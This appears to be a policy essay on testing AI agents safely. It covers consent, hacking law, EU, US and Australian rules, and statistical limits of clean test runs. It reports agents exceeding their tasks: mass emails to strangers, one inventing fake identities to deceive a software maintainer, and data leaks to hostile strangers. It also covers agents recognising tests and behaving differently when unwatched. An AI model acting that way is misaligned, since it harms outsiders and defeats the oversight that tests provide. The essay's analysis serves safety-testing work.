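Asking 27,000 users for consent in advance would have been impractical. The university was responsible for protecting their records and had good reason to look for leaks, and the weaknesses were fixed before publication. Although the university did not consent on the users' behalf, these facts make a reasonable case for proceeding without their consent, provided that testers look at no more data than they need to prove a leak.

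### When the environment is not what both sides believe

Rules of engagement work only if the test environment behaves as both sides expect. If a fictional target's name leads to a real company, an agent can attack an outsider while following its list of targets. If both sides believe the environment is offline, they may not list any excluded websites. Both mistakes occurred in the 2026 tests that Irregular built. SC Media reports that the disclosures by Irregular's customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, stemmed from the same fault in one test scenario.

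An ordinary contract deals badly with a shared fault, because it requires notification only if something goes wrong in the customer's own test. The SC Media column proposes three additions:

- The evaluator keeps a dated record of every run, including the software version, the network access actually in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards.
- It notifies every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault came to light in another customer's test.
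- On request, it checks a customer's earlier runs against the fault and reports the result.

Suppose an evaluator discovers in June that one version of its software had an open internet connection. Under these terms, a company that had ordered tests in March could quickly learn whether its agent had used that version. Without the records, the evaluator would have to reconstruct the set-up from whatever logs remained. The column is an opinion piece, but participants raised similar concerns at a workshop the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in May 2026. They identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

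These terms mainly protect the customer. An outsider whose server the agent attacked isn't a party to the contract and will probably never see it. The records would make it easier to identify that person, but the contract should also specify who must contact them and how soon.

### The AI Village emails

AI Village, a public project run by the non-profit Sage, began in April 2025 by giving four AI agents a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising money for charity. According to Willison's reconstruction of later events, the goal for Christmas Day was to do random acts of kindness. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to well-known programmers, according to the project's own summary, cited in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*.

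One email thanked Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and he responded furiously in public. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, and the programmer Dan Abramov also complained. The agents then began designing an opt-in system. The dispute is purely about consent, because the agents had not broken into any systems.

Sage arguably didn't need the recipients' consent. Anyone may write to a stranger to say thank you, and people with public email addresses get unsolicited messages every day. The harm to each recipient was small. According to Gizmodo, Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, acknowledged that Pike had had a strongly negative experience but defended the project as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. The agents' response to the complaints was also informative, and Sage couldn't have observed it if nobody had received an email.

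On the other side, a person who writes a thank-you note spends some time on it and usually means it. An agent can send hundreds with almost no effort, while each recipient has to read one and work out what it is. More importantly, the recipients became part of an experiment. If every agent project is allowed to email strangers because one email does little harm, well-known people could receive a great many.

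The Common Rule, which covers federally supported research on people in the US, applies when investigators obtain information about a living person through intervention or interaction and then study or use it. Sage could argue that it was studying the agents, not the programmers. That argument is weaker for the complaints, because the recipients' reactions became part of what the agents had to deal with. The rule also doesn't bind every privately funded project.

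The case for consent is stronger here because Sage could have learned most of the same things without involving strangers. Software could have held each email before it left, as ClawBench does with orders and applications, and Sage would still have seen that the agents took kindness to mean mass email. To see how the agents handled complaints, Sage could have recruited a few dozen people willing to receive odd messages and answer honestly. Volunteers might be more forgiving than Pike, but that loss of realism seems small compared with the benefit of leaving everyone else alone.

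A reasonable rule for live tests would require consent when contacting people is part of the experiment. If asking in advance would defeat a legitimate purpose, the rule would instead require a person to approve each message. For example, the App Store test used Apple's ordinary review process without asking the reviewers, but Kapoor and colleagues kept it to one submission. Banning agents from contacting anyone without prior consent would go too far, since it would also prevent an assistant from answering a customer who wrote first.

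### Unauthorised access in Britain and America

The law on hacking mainly concerns authorisation. In the UK, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is authorised only if the person is entitled to control that kind of access or has consent from someone who is. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so.

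The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, to obtain information. It also prohibits deliberately damaging a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not when they misuse information they were allowed to obtain.

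If the email assistant uses the employee's login to open a payroll database she isn't allowed to use, its access may be unauthorised. If it sends a stranger a file she is allowed to open, the leak may be far more damaging but would be hard to treat as unauthorised access under *Van Buren*. Other laws, such as those on data protection or trade secrets, might still apply.

Liability under both statutes depends on what a person knew or intended, and an agent isn't a person. A tester who honestly believed that an agent was offline would probably lack the knowledge required under section 1, but that would be much harder to argue for a tester who discovered the connection and let the run continue. Even without a crime, someone whose system was damaged might sue for negligence. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but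 this policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and the department expects researchers to design their work to avoid harm to the public.

These laws would hardly touch the AI Village emails, because sending a message to a public address normally involves no unauthorised access.

### The EU's rules on real-world testing

The European Union's AI Act goes further and regulates consent in some tests. Article 57 requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, which are legal arrangements and don't necessarily involve software isolation. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan that can include real-world testing. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't face fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to third parties.

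Article 60 covers real-world tests outside these sandboxes. The company must submit a plan to the authorities, obtain approval and register the test. It can test for up to six months, with one possible extension of the same length. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Article 61 requires the company to tell participants, before they consent, about the purpose and duration of the test, any likely inconvenience, their right to refuse or withdraw, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. Article 60 makes a limited exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test.

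These rules cover fewer agents than their titles suggest. In its original 2024 form, Article 60 applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. It would usually cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not a general email assistant, AI Village or an agent attacking a practice network. The regulatory sandboxes under Article 57 aren't limited to high-risk systems, but a company has to apply to enter one.

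Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In its original proposal for those amendments, the European Commission also proposed extending Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices, and letting the EU's AI Office run its own regulatory sandbox. These provisions may have changed before adoption, so companies planning a test need to check the amended articles.

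Even when Articles 60 and 61 apply, they are a poor fit for accidental contact. The Act defines a test subject as a person who participates in the test, which describes a job applicant better than a stranger whom the agent emails. The requirement that outputs be reversible also works better for a hiring recommendation, which the company can ignore, than for an action such as sending an email, which can't be undone once someone has read it.

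### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence". The term here means AI in general, so the practices are about AI agents that exist now. According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order tells US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in their official statements and in any document that isn't a statute. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the order's number as 14434 in *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026).

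They are voluntary and mainly meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The lawyer Frances Green, writing in the National Law Review, expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which would give them some legal weight.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. These must serve to define the task's scope or keep humans in charge, and they can be implicit. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it.

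This definition excludes some serious failures. When Jarvis leaked planted bank details in *Agents of Chaos*, a hostile stranger had asked for them, so the leak probably doesn't count. Neither does a theft caused by prompt injection. UK AISI's agent does fit the definition, because nobody had told it to deceive a software maintainer. The AI Village emails are harder to classify. Sage hadn't told the agents to write to programmers, but it had given them a very broad goal, and it isn't clear that they broke even an implicit rule.

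The exclusion makes sense for finding out whether an agent departed from its task by itself, since that needs a different remedy from an attack. But a company that counted only control incidents would leave out much of the harm its tests could cause, because stolen data or malware affects the outsider who receives it in much the same way whether or not someone prompted the agent to send it.

Under the practices, operators should give an agent only the internet access its task needs, restrict it to approved destinations, and route its traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should use AI agents to attack their own control measures only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. This limit could leave many outsiders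 unprotected, because a volunteer's software project or a small shop may not count as a critical system.

### Australia's guidance and the position of outsiders

Australia published *Securing AI testing environments* on its government cyber security website on 12 November 2026. Its scope is narrower than that of the American practices. It covers tests of AI models and agents for cyber security work, especially when they have access to tools, credentials or networks, or when testers have reduced their safeguards, but not the security of agents in everyday use. The guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which is sensible because instructions had little effect in some of the 2026 tests.

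Its first key action is threat modelling, to identify how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. Testers should also use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and test their emergency shutdown before they need it. The table compares these actions with the American practices and the EU's rules.

| Document | Treatment of outsiders | Conditions for live access |
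|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Participants must consent, and the company is liable for damage | An approved plan, a time limit and reversible outputs |
| American practices | Organisations should notify those whose systems an agent compromised | Access the task needs, strict network limits, and senior leaders who accept the risk |
| Australian key actions | Testers should contain agents, but the actions include no step for consent or notification | Threat modelling first, then limited permissions and a tested shutdown |

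Only the EU's rules let people outside the company decide whether a test goes ahead, and only for a limited set of uses. In the American practices, senior leaders of the organisation that benefits from the test decide whether the risk is acceptable. They should therefore have to explain why they can't answer their question in a closed environment. Needing to see how an agent handles a real network, as in the ARTEMIS study, is a better reason than convenience, but the network's owner must still agree.

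The American practices do more for outsiders after an incident. They call for notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those who weren't its final target, and for sharing timelines and transcripts with the people responding. But the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices give affected outsiders too little guidance. He has an interest in this view because his company sells security services. His criticism also seems a little unfair, since the document was written for testers.

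His point about timing is more persuasive. He reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach and that Google took about four months to confirm another. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, so a late warning can arrive after the logs have been deleted. A tester who suspects that an agent has reached an outside system should immediately ask that system's owner to preserve the logs, even if the investigation has barely started.

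## Choosing the test setting from the threat model

Preserved logs help only after an agent has reached someone else's system. A safer test setting can prevent that contact, and the argument for letting the threat model decide the setting has four premises:

1. A test result supports claims only about the attackers, access and consequences that the test represented.
2. Some failures in deployment depend on features that closed tests lack.
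3. Live tests can harm outsiders, and a more capable agent can do more harm.
4. An imitation environment can supply much of the missing realism at lower risk.

Testers should therefore write the threat model first, then choose the safest setting in which they can answer the questions that follow from it. They should use live access only when no safer setting would work. The table applies this rule to a coding agent, which writes and runs software.

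| Question | Safest setting that can answer it | Who could be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent break into a well-defended network? | An offline cyber range | Nobody outside the test |
| Do hidden instructions in a bug report make it leak a password? | An imitation code repository with a fake password | Nobody outside the test |
| Does it go beyond its task when the proper route fails? | An imitation in which that route fails | Nobody outside the test |
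| Does a real hosting service refuse actions that the agent has no permission for? | The real service, with accounts that the testers own | The service's operator |
| How do people react when it asks them for access? | Real accounts and consenting participants | Participants |

Two of these questions need real services or real people, but none needs a stranger.

The argument also assumes that protecting outsiders is worth the time and money a safer setting takes. Months of work on a cyber range are easy to justify for agents that might attack strangers, but copying a public weather site just to keep an agent from loading the real one would waste money.

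### Failures that nobody listed

A model's measured failure rate depends partly on the test, so it can change even when the model stays the same. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the security company APIsec, lists the parts of a test that affect the rate: how testers try to provoke a failure, how they score it, which threat model they use and how they sample cases.

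Kaur also explains why a high attack success rate doesn't make a test informative. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time on an unsafe agent and 10% of the time on a safe one. A failed attack is then nine times as likely with the safe agent, so even one failure is useful evidence that the agent is safe. If the attack works 90% of the time on both, testers can't learn from a failure which agent they have.

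*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) recommends reporting three facts with every benchmark score: what authority the threat has, how the agent is exposed to it, and whether the agent completed a harmful action or only attempted it. Many published tests cover only a narrow range of threats. Most security evaluations use a fixed attack strategy, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), so their results don't support claims about adaptive attackers. The survey also notes that benchmarks that test agents one at a time can't show how an attack spreads through a group.

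One objection to choosing the setting this way is that a threat model includes only the failures its writers thought of, so testers may choose a setting in which an unlisted failure can't occur. Before July 2026, for example, few testers would have listed an agent that invents several people to pressure a software maintainer.

Testers can partly answer this by using a broader threat model for containment than for measurement. They can list every system an agent can reach even though they can't list every way it might fail. UK AISI, for example, could have listed "anyone on the internet" without predicting the fake identities. The broader model protects outsiders but doesn't help testers discover the failure.

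Open-ended tasks on a closed range help testers discover new kinds of failure, and a statistical method can tell them when to stop looking. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the chance that the next run will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound changes as results come in, and testers stop once it falls below a threshold they have chosen. They don't have to predict what the failures will be.

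However, the method assumes that every input comes independently from the same distribution. If no task in the imitation involves an expired password, testers cannot infer from a low bound what the agent does when a password expires. The objection therefore still holds for failures that depend on something found only in deployment. It justifies some live testing without a specific failure in mind, preferably with consenting participants, as in *Agents of Chaos*.

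### Limits that hide what an agent can do

Live sites have defences against bots, real customers haggle, and physical lights flicker when simulated ones don't. These differences support the premise that closed tests leave out causes of failure. They also suggest an objection to relying on closed tests, which is that tight limits make an agent look less capable than it is. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, warns that testers who block every difficult route in advance may underestimate what the system could do under an attacker's control. UK AISI gave its agents internet access for a similar reason.

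Testers can limit what an agent can affect without limiting its tools. If the agent fails because it lacks something a real attacker would have, testers can add a copy of it to the environment and run the test again. Closed tests can also demonstrate very strong capabilities, as UK AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on its offline range did.

An agent's failure under tight limits is much weaker evidence than a success. It doesn't justify telling customers or regulators that the agent is incapable of the attack, and this part of the objection has no complete answer. The problem is worst for the most dangerous capabilities, where a live test would teach testers the most but is also most likely to cause serious harm. Testers should then design safeguards as if the agent has the capability. If they are wrong, some of the safeguards will be unnecessary, whereas an unsafe live test would harm outsiders.

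### Release as a live test

The 2026 incidents leave little doubt that live tests can harm outsiders. Greater capability mainly increases the damage an agent can do when it misbehaves, and doesn't necessarily make it misbehave more often. In Anthropic's replica of its own incidents, newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5.

But releasing an agent also exposes outsiders to it, usually with less supervision than in a test. A developer that refuses to try an agent on 20 real tasks may soon let customers use it on thousands. Diario TI argues that if the industry stopped testing for fear of what it might find, it would deploy these systems with less information.

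Invented figures can illustrate the strength of this objection. Suppose an agent harms an outsider in 5% of real tasks, for a reason that closed tests miss. A trial of 20 real tasks would cause one harmful action on average and have a 64% chance of revealing the problem. Releasing the agent without a trial would cause about 500 harmful actions over 10,000 tasks. Even someone who cared only about outsiders would prefer to run the trial.

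Under the argument for choosing the safest adequate setting, testers may run such a trial because nothing safer had revealed the problem. They must also reduce the harm, for example by having a person approve each outgoing message.

The objection is much weaker for tests that don't resemble the release. No customer could buy the models as UK AISI configured them in July, so keeping its agents offline wouldn't have moved the same risk to customers. The exception is a model whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers that define it), because anyone can then run it without the developer's filters.

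After release, a company can learn from what has already happened. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, ask how much existing logs show about a proposed change, such as a stricter rule for blocking risky commands. They note that a live trial exposes users to the very risk that the company wants to assess. Their method replays each logged run up to the first step at which the new rule would act differently:

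- If the two rules never differ, the logged outcome still applies.
- If the new rule would end the run, the company decides in advance how to count a stopped run. It also needs to know whether any harm occurred before that point.
- If the agent would carry on after a refusal, the log can't show what it would do next. Testers restore a saved copy of the environment and run the agent from there.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on two rules that refused risky commands but let the agent try something else. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to decide whether either rule was acceptable. Rerunning only the blocked cases led to the same decisions as a full test of the changed agent, with half as many agent calls. Zhao and colleagues call the full test "live", but both tests took place in a sandbox, so the saving might differ in a real company. The predictions went wrong when the agent was told about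 the rule in advance.

A company preparing its first release has no such logs. Its customers can decide whether to use the agent, but the people who receive the agent's messages can't. If the company intends to release the agent anyway, concern for those people is a reason to run a small, supervised live trial first.

### Imitations that an agent recognises

Imitation environments are becoming easier to build. *WebAnything* (2026) builds local, repeatable environments for specified websites. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes copies that keep an agent's changes after the site restarts. With these tools, imitations can more plausibly provide much of the realism of a live test, but an agent may still recognise that a convincing copy is not the real site.

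A large test can be much less informative than it looks if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Kaur considers a model that adopts one strategy as soon as it infers this. More runs then mostly repeat that strategy, so 300 good results may provide little more evidence about deployment than a handful would.

Varying the set-up, as Aonzo and colleagues recommend, makes an agent less likely to recognise that it is being tested. Such recognition matters less in capability tests. Live tests can also have this problem, because an empty account, a strangely worded task or an approval screen can make a real service look like a test.

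The objection remains strong for tendency tests, since no method shows that testers have removed every clue that the agent is being tested. A developer can honestly claim that its agent behaved well in the simulated deployment, but not that it would do so when it believes nobody is watching. Monitoring after release provides better evidence because the agent is doing ordinary work, although by then a failure can harm someone.

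### The AI Sandboxes framework

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, June 2026), a paper by researchers at Fujitsu, offers a systematic way to decide which claims a test supports. Its framework covers robots, vehicles and industrial machinery as well as software agents. The paper uses "sandbox" more broadly than usual, to include supervised real-world trials.

They describe a test apparatus as

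S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

In a test of a coding agent, U is the agent and E is the environment, such as a copy of a code repository. B is the boundary around the test, and C is everything the testers can vary, including tasks and planted obstacles. M is the monitoring, I is the means of intervening, and A is the saved evidence. R is the risk that remains, such as a connection nobody noticed.

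Singh and colleagues distinguish test results from claims about deployment. A test might show that an agent "took no out-of-scope action in these runs." Concluding that it "will stay in scope on customers' code" requires assumptions about realism, coverage, monitoring, containment, transfer to real use and oversight. Reviewers can check those assumptions against fifteen dimensions of evidence.

| Dimension | What reviewers check |
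|---|---|
| Sensing and world fidelity | Do inputs and surroundings match real ones? |
| Controllability | Can testers vary scenarios, faults and attacks? |
| Observability | Do the records show what happened, including hidden changes? |
| Containment | Do tested controls limit possible harm? |
| Reproducibility | Can someone repeat the test with the same versions and settings? |
| Scenario portability | Does a scenario behave the same way in other tools? |
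| Timing fidelity | Are delays and deadlines realistic? |
| Network realism | Do connections and traffic resemble the target network? |
| Actuator and plant realism | Does simulated machinery respond like real machinery? |
| Hardware and software integration | Does the test include production software and devices? |
| Simulation-to-reality transfer | Do simulated results agree with real ones? |
| Attack and fault injection | Does the test include credible attackers and faults? |
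| Scalability | Can testers afford enough runs? |
| Openness and auditability | Can reviewers inspect the code, data and logs? |
| Governance records | Do records show who approved the test and accepted its risks? |

Reviewers grade the evidence on each dimension as absent, weak, moderate or strong in relation to a particular claim. They then pick out the necessary dimensions, meaning those whose failure would be enough to invalidate the argument. The claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade among them:

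grade of the claim ≤ min(grades of its necessary dimensions).

In one of the paper's examples, an agent does well in WebArena and in ToolSandbox, which has simulated tools, and someone claims this shows the agent can safely use real accounts. Observability and reproducibility are strong because the records are complete and the tests are repeatable. But containment is absent, since there is no evidence that permission controls would restrain the agent on a real account. If the tests also left out prompt injection and irreversible actions, the evidence on attacks and transfer is weak.

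The safety claim therefore gets the grade "absent". Running ten times as many sandbox tasks wouldn't raise the grade, although the results would still support the narrower claim that the agent can complete tasks with the simulated tools.

The rule guards well against impressive scores that have little to do with the claim. But the grades are coarse. A developer could fix four of five weaknesses without raising the overall grade, because the fifth still limits it. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the full set of grades, which gives readers a better idea of progress. They also say that a grade isn't a probability of safety, and that strong grades on every dimension wouldn't prove a claim.

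The result also depends heavily on who chooses the necessary dimensions. In the example, if the developer left containment off the list, the grade would rise from "absent" to "weak" without any new evidence. Singh and colleagues say reviewers must not drop a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but someone independent has to enforce that rule.

A simple minimum doesn't let one safeguard make up for a weakness elsewhere. But weak evidence about the agent's judgement might matter less if, for instance, a person has to approve every change before it leaves the company. Singh and colleagues treat this as a different claim, about the agent and the safeguard together, and require evidence that the safeguard works. This is reasonable, because approval software can also fail.

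Under the rule, a claim about real accounts does not always need a live test with outsiders. In the example, the missing evidence concerns permissions, which testers can check on the real service with accounts they own. The framework is most useful for finding a specific gap like this one, which testers may be able to close with a much safer test than open access to the internet.

### What 300 clean runs show

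The figures in this example are invented. A company tests a coding agent 300 times in an imitation of a code-hosting site, and the agent takes no out-of-scope action.

If the true chance of such an action is p per run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. To find the 95% upper bound, the testers look for the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

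(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the shortcut 3/n when there are more than 30 patients, which gives exactly 1% here. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact bound to AI systems and finds that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a failure rate is below 5%.

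The bound means that the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, though the true rate could be zero. If the same rate applied in live use, another 300 runs could produce an average of up to about three out-of-scope actions (300 × 0.0099), and 10,000 runs could produce an average of up to 99.

A clean result is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. By Kaur's method, 300 clean runs are about 4.5 times as likely from an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% as from one with a rate of 1%. But they are only about 1.16 times as likely from an agent with a rate of 0.05% as from one with a rate of 0.1%, so the company has learned almost nothing about failures that happen once in a thousand runs.

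Even the 1% bound could be too optimistic if the runs aren't independent, for example if the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times each. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* deals with the same problem in children who received a dental treatment more than once. The researchers couldn't estimate how similar a child's repeated results were because the data contained no bad reactions, so they calculated bounds for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

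A standard correction for ten repeats divides the number of runs by 1 + 9r, where r is the correlation between repeats. If r is 0, 0.5 or 1, the 300 coding runs count as 300, about 55 or 30 independent runs, and the upper bound becomes 1.0%, 5.3% or 9.5%. Adding varied tasks would therefore be more useful than adding repeats.

The testers also have to notice out-of-scope actions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical trials that found no bad reactions to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the company's monitoring catches only half the out-of-scope actions, the upper bound on the true rate doubles to about 2%.

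### What 20 live runs add

The company now tries the agent on 20 real tasks, in repositories whose owners have agreed to take part. Staff watch each run and must approve any action that would affect someone else before the agent takes it. They count attempts as well as completed actions, because the approval step might block the behaviour they want to measure. They find no attempted or completed instances of that behaviour in the 20 runs.

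The upper bound for live use is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139, or about 14%.

The company could combine the two stages and calculate a bound of 0.93% from 320 clean runs. But this would assume that the agent fails equally often in the imitation and in live use, which the live stage was supposed to check. To establish a 1% bound from live use alone, the company would need about 300 clean runs. If the true rate were 1%, 300 live runs would produce three out-of-scope actions on average, so the company would risk causing the harm it wanted to rule out.

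In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) combine a few real robot trials with many simulated ones. They run some tasks in both settings and use the average difference to correct the simulated score. Suppose the coding agent completes 80% of all its simulated tasks. On 20 tasks that it attempts in both settings, it completes 85% in simulation and 70% in live use, a difference of 15 points. The corrected estimate is 80% − 15 points = 65%.

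Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer physical trials to reach similar certainty, but found that simulation gives no benefit if it differs too much from reality. Their method can't improve the company's bound on out-of-scope actions, because the imitation runs all had the same result, zero, and so can't help predict which live run will go wrong. The company still has only 20 informative results for estimating that bound.

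Twenty live runs are still enough to detect a frequent problem. If the agent went out of scope in 10% of live runs, the company would have about an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be only 18%. One out-of-scope action would therefore not prove that the imitation was misleading, although the company should stop and investigate. Out-of-scope actions in two runs would be strong evidence that it was, because a 1% rate would produce two or more such runs in 20 less than 2% of the time.

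A small live stage is often better at finding what the imitation lacks. Suppose one real task in ten involves an expired password, which never happens in the imitation, and the agent responds by using a colleague's password 20% of the time. This adds about two percentage points to the live rate of out-of-scope actions. In 20 live runs, the company has an 88% chance of encountering an expired password but only a 33% chance of seeing the agent use a colleague's password.

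The testers will probably miss the problem if they count only out-of-scope actions, but they will probably notice the expired passwords if they compare the live logs with the imitation. They can then put an expired password and a fake version of a colleague's password in each of the next 300 imitation runs. The agent would misuse the fake password about 60 times, and nobody outside the company would be at risk.

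### Moving from one stage to the next

Staged testing starts with the safest setting and adds access only when testers have a reason. Diario TI proposes three levels. The first uses simulated networks, copied services and invented targets. The second uses closely monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. The third allows access to external systems in exceptional cases, with a list of destinations, human approval for actions that change anything, and monitoring that can block an action before it takes effect.

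Singh and colleagues describe a longer sequence for physical systems. It starts with a fixed benchmark, then moves to simulation, tests with production software and hardware, a supervised field trial, and monitoring after release. Each stage drops one simplifying assumption. At each new stage, testers should state which new assumption they are testing and which controls they have added. For the coding agent, the company might say, "We are testing whether the agent stays in scope with real repositories. It can connect only to this hosting service, and staff must approve every change."

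Testers need to return to the imitation when a live run reveals a feature it lacks, and they may need to repeat earlier stages for a new model or tool. Before each live stage, they should decide what would make them stop. Diario TI recommends that the team measuring an agent's maximum capability not have sole authority over whether a connection stays open. In the coding example, the company could let a security engineer cut the agent's access without asking the testers.
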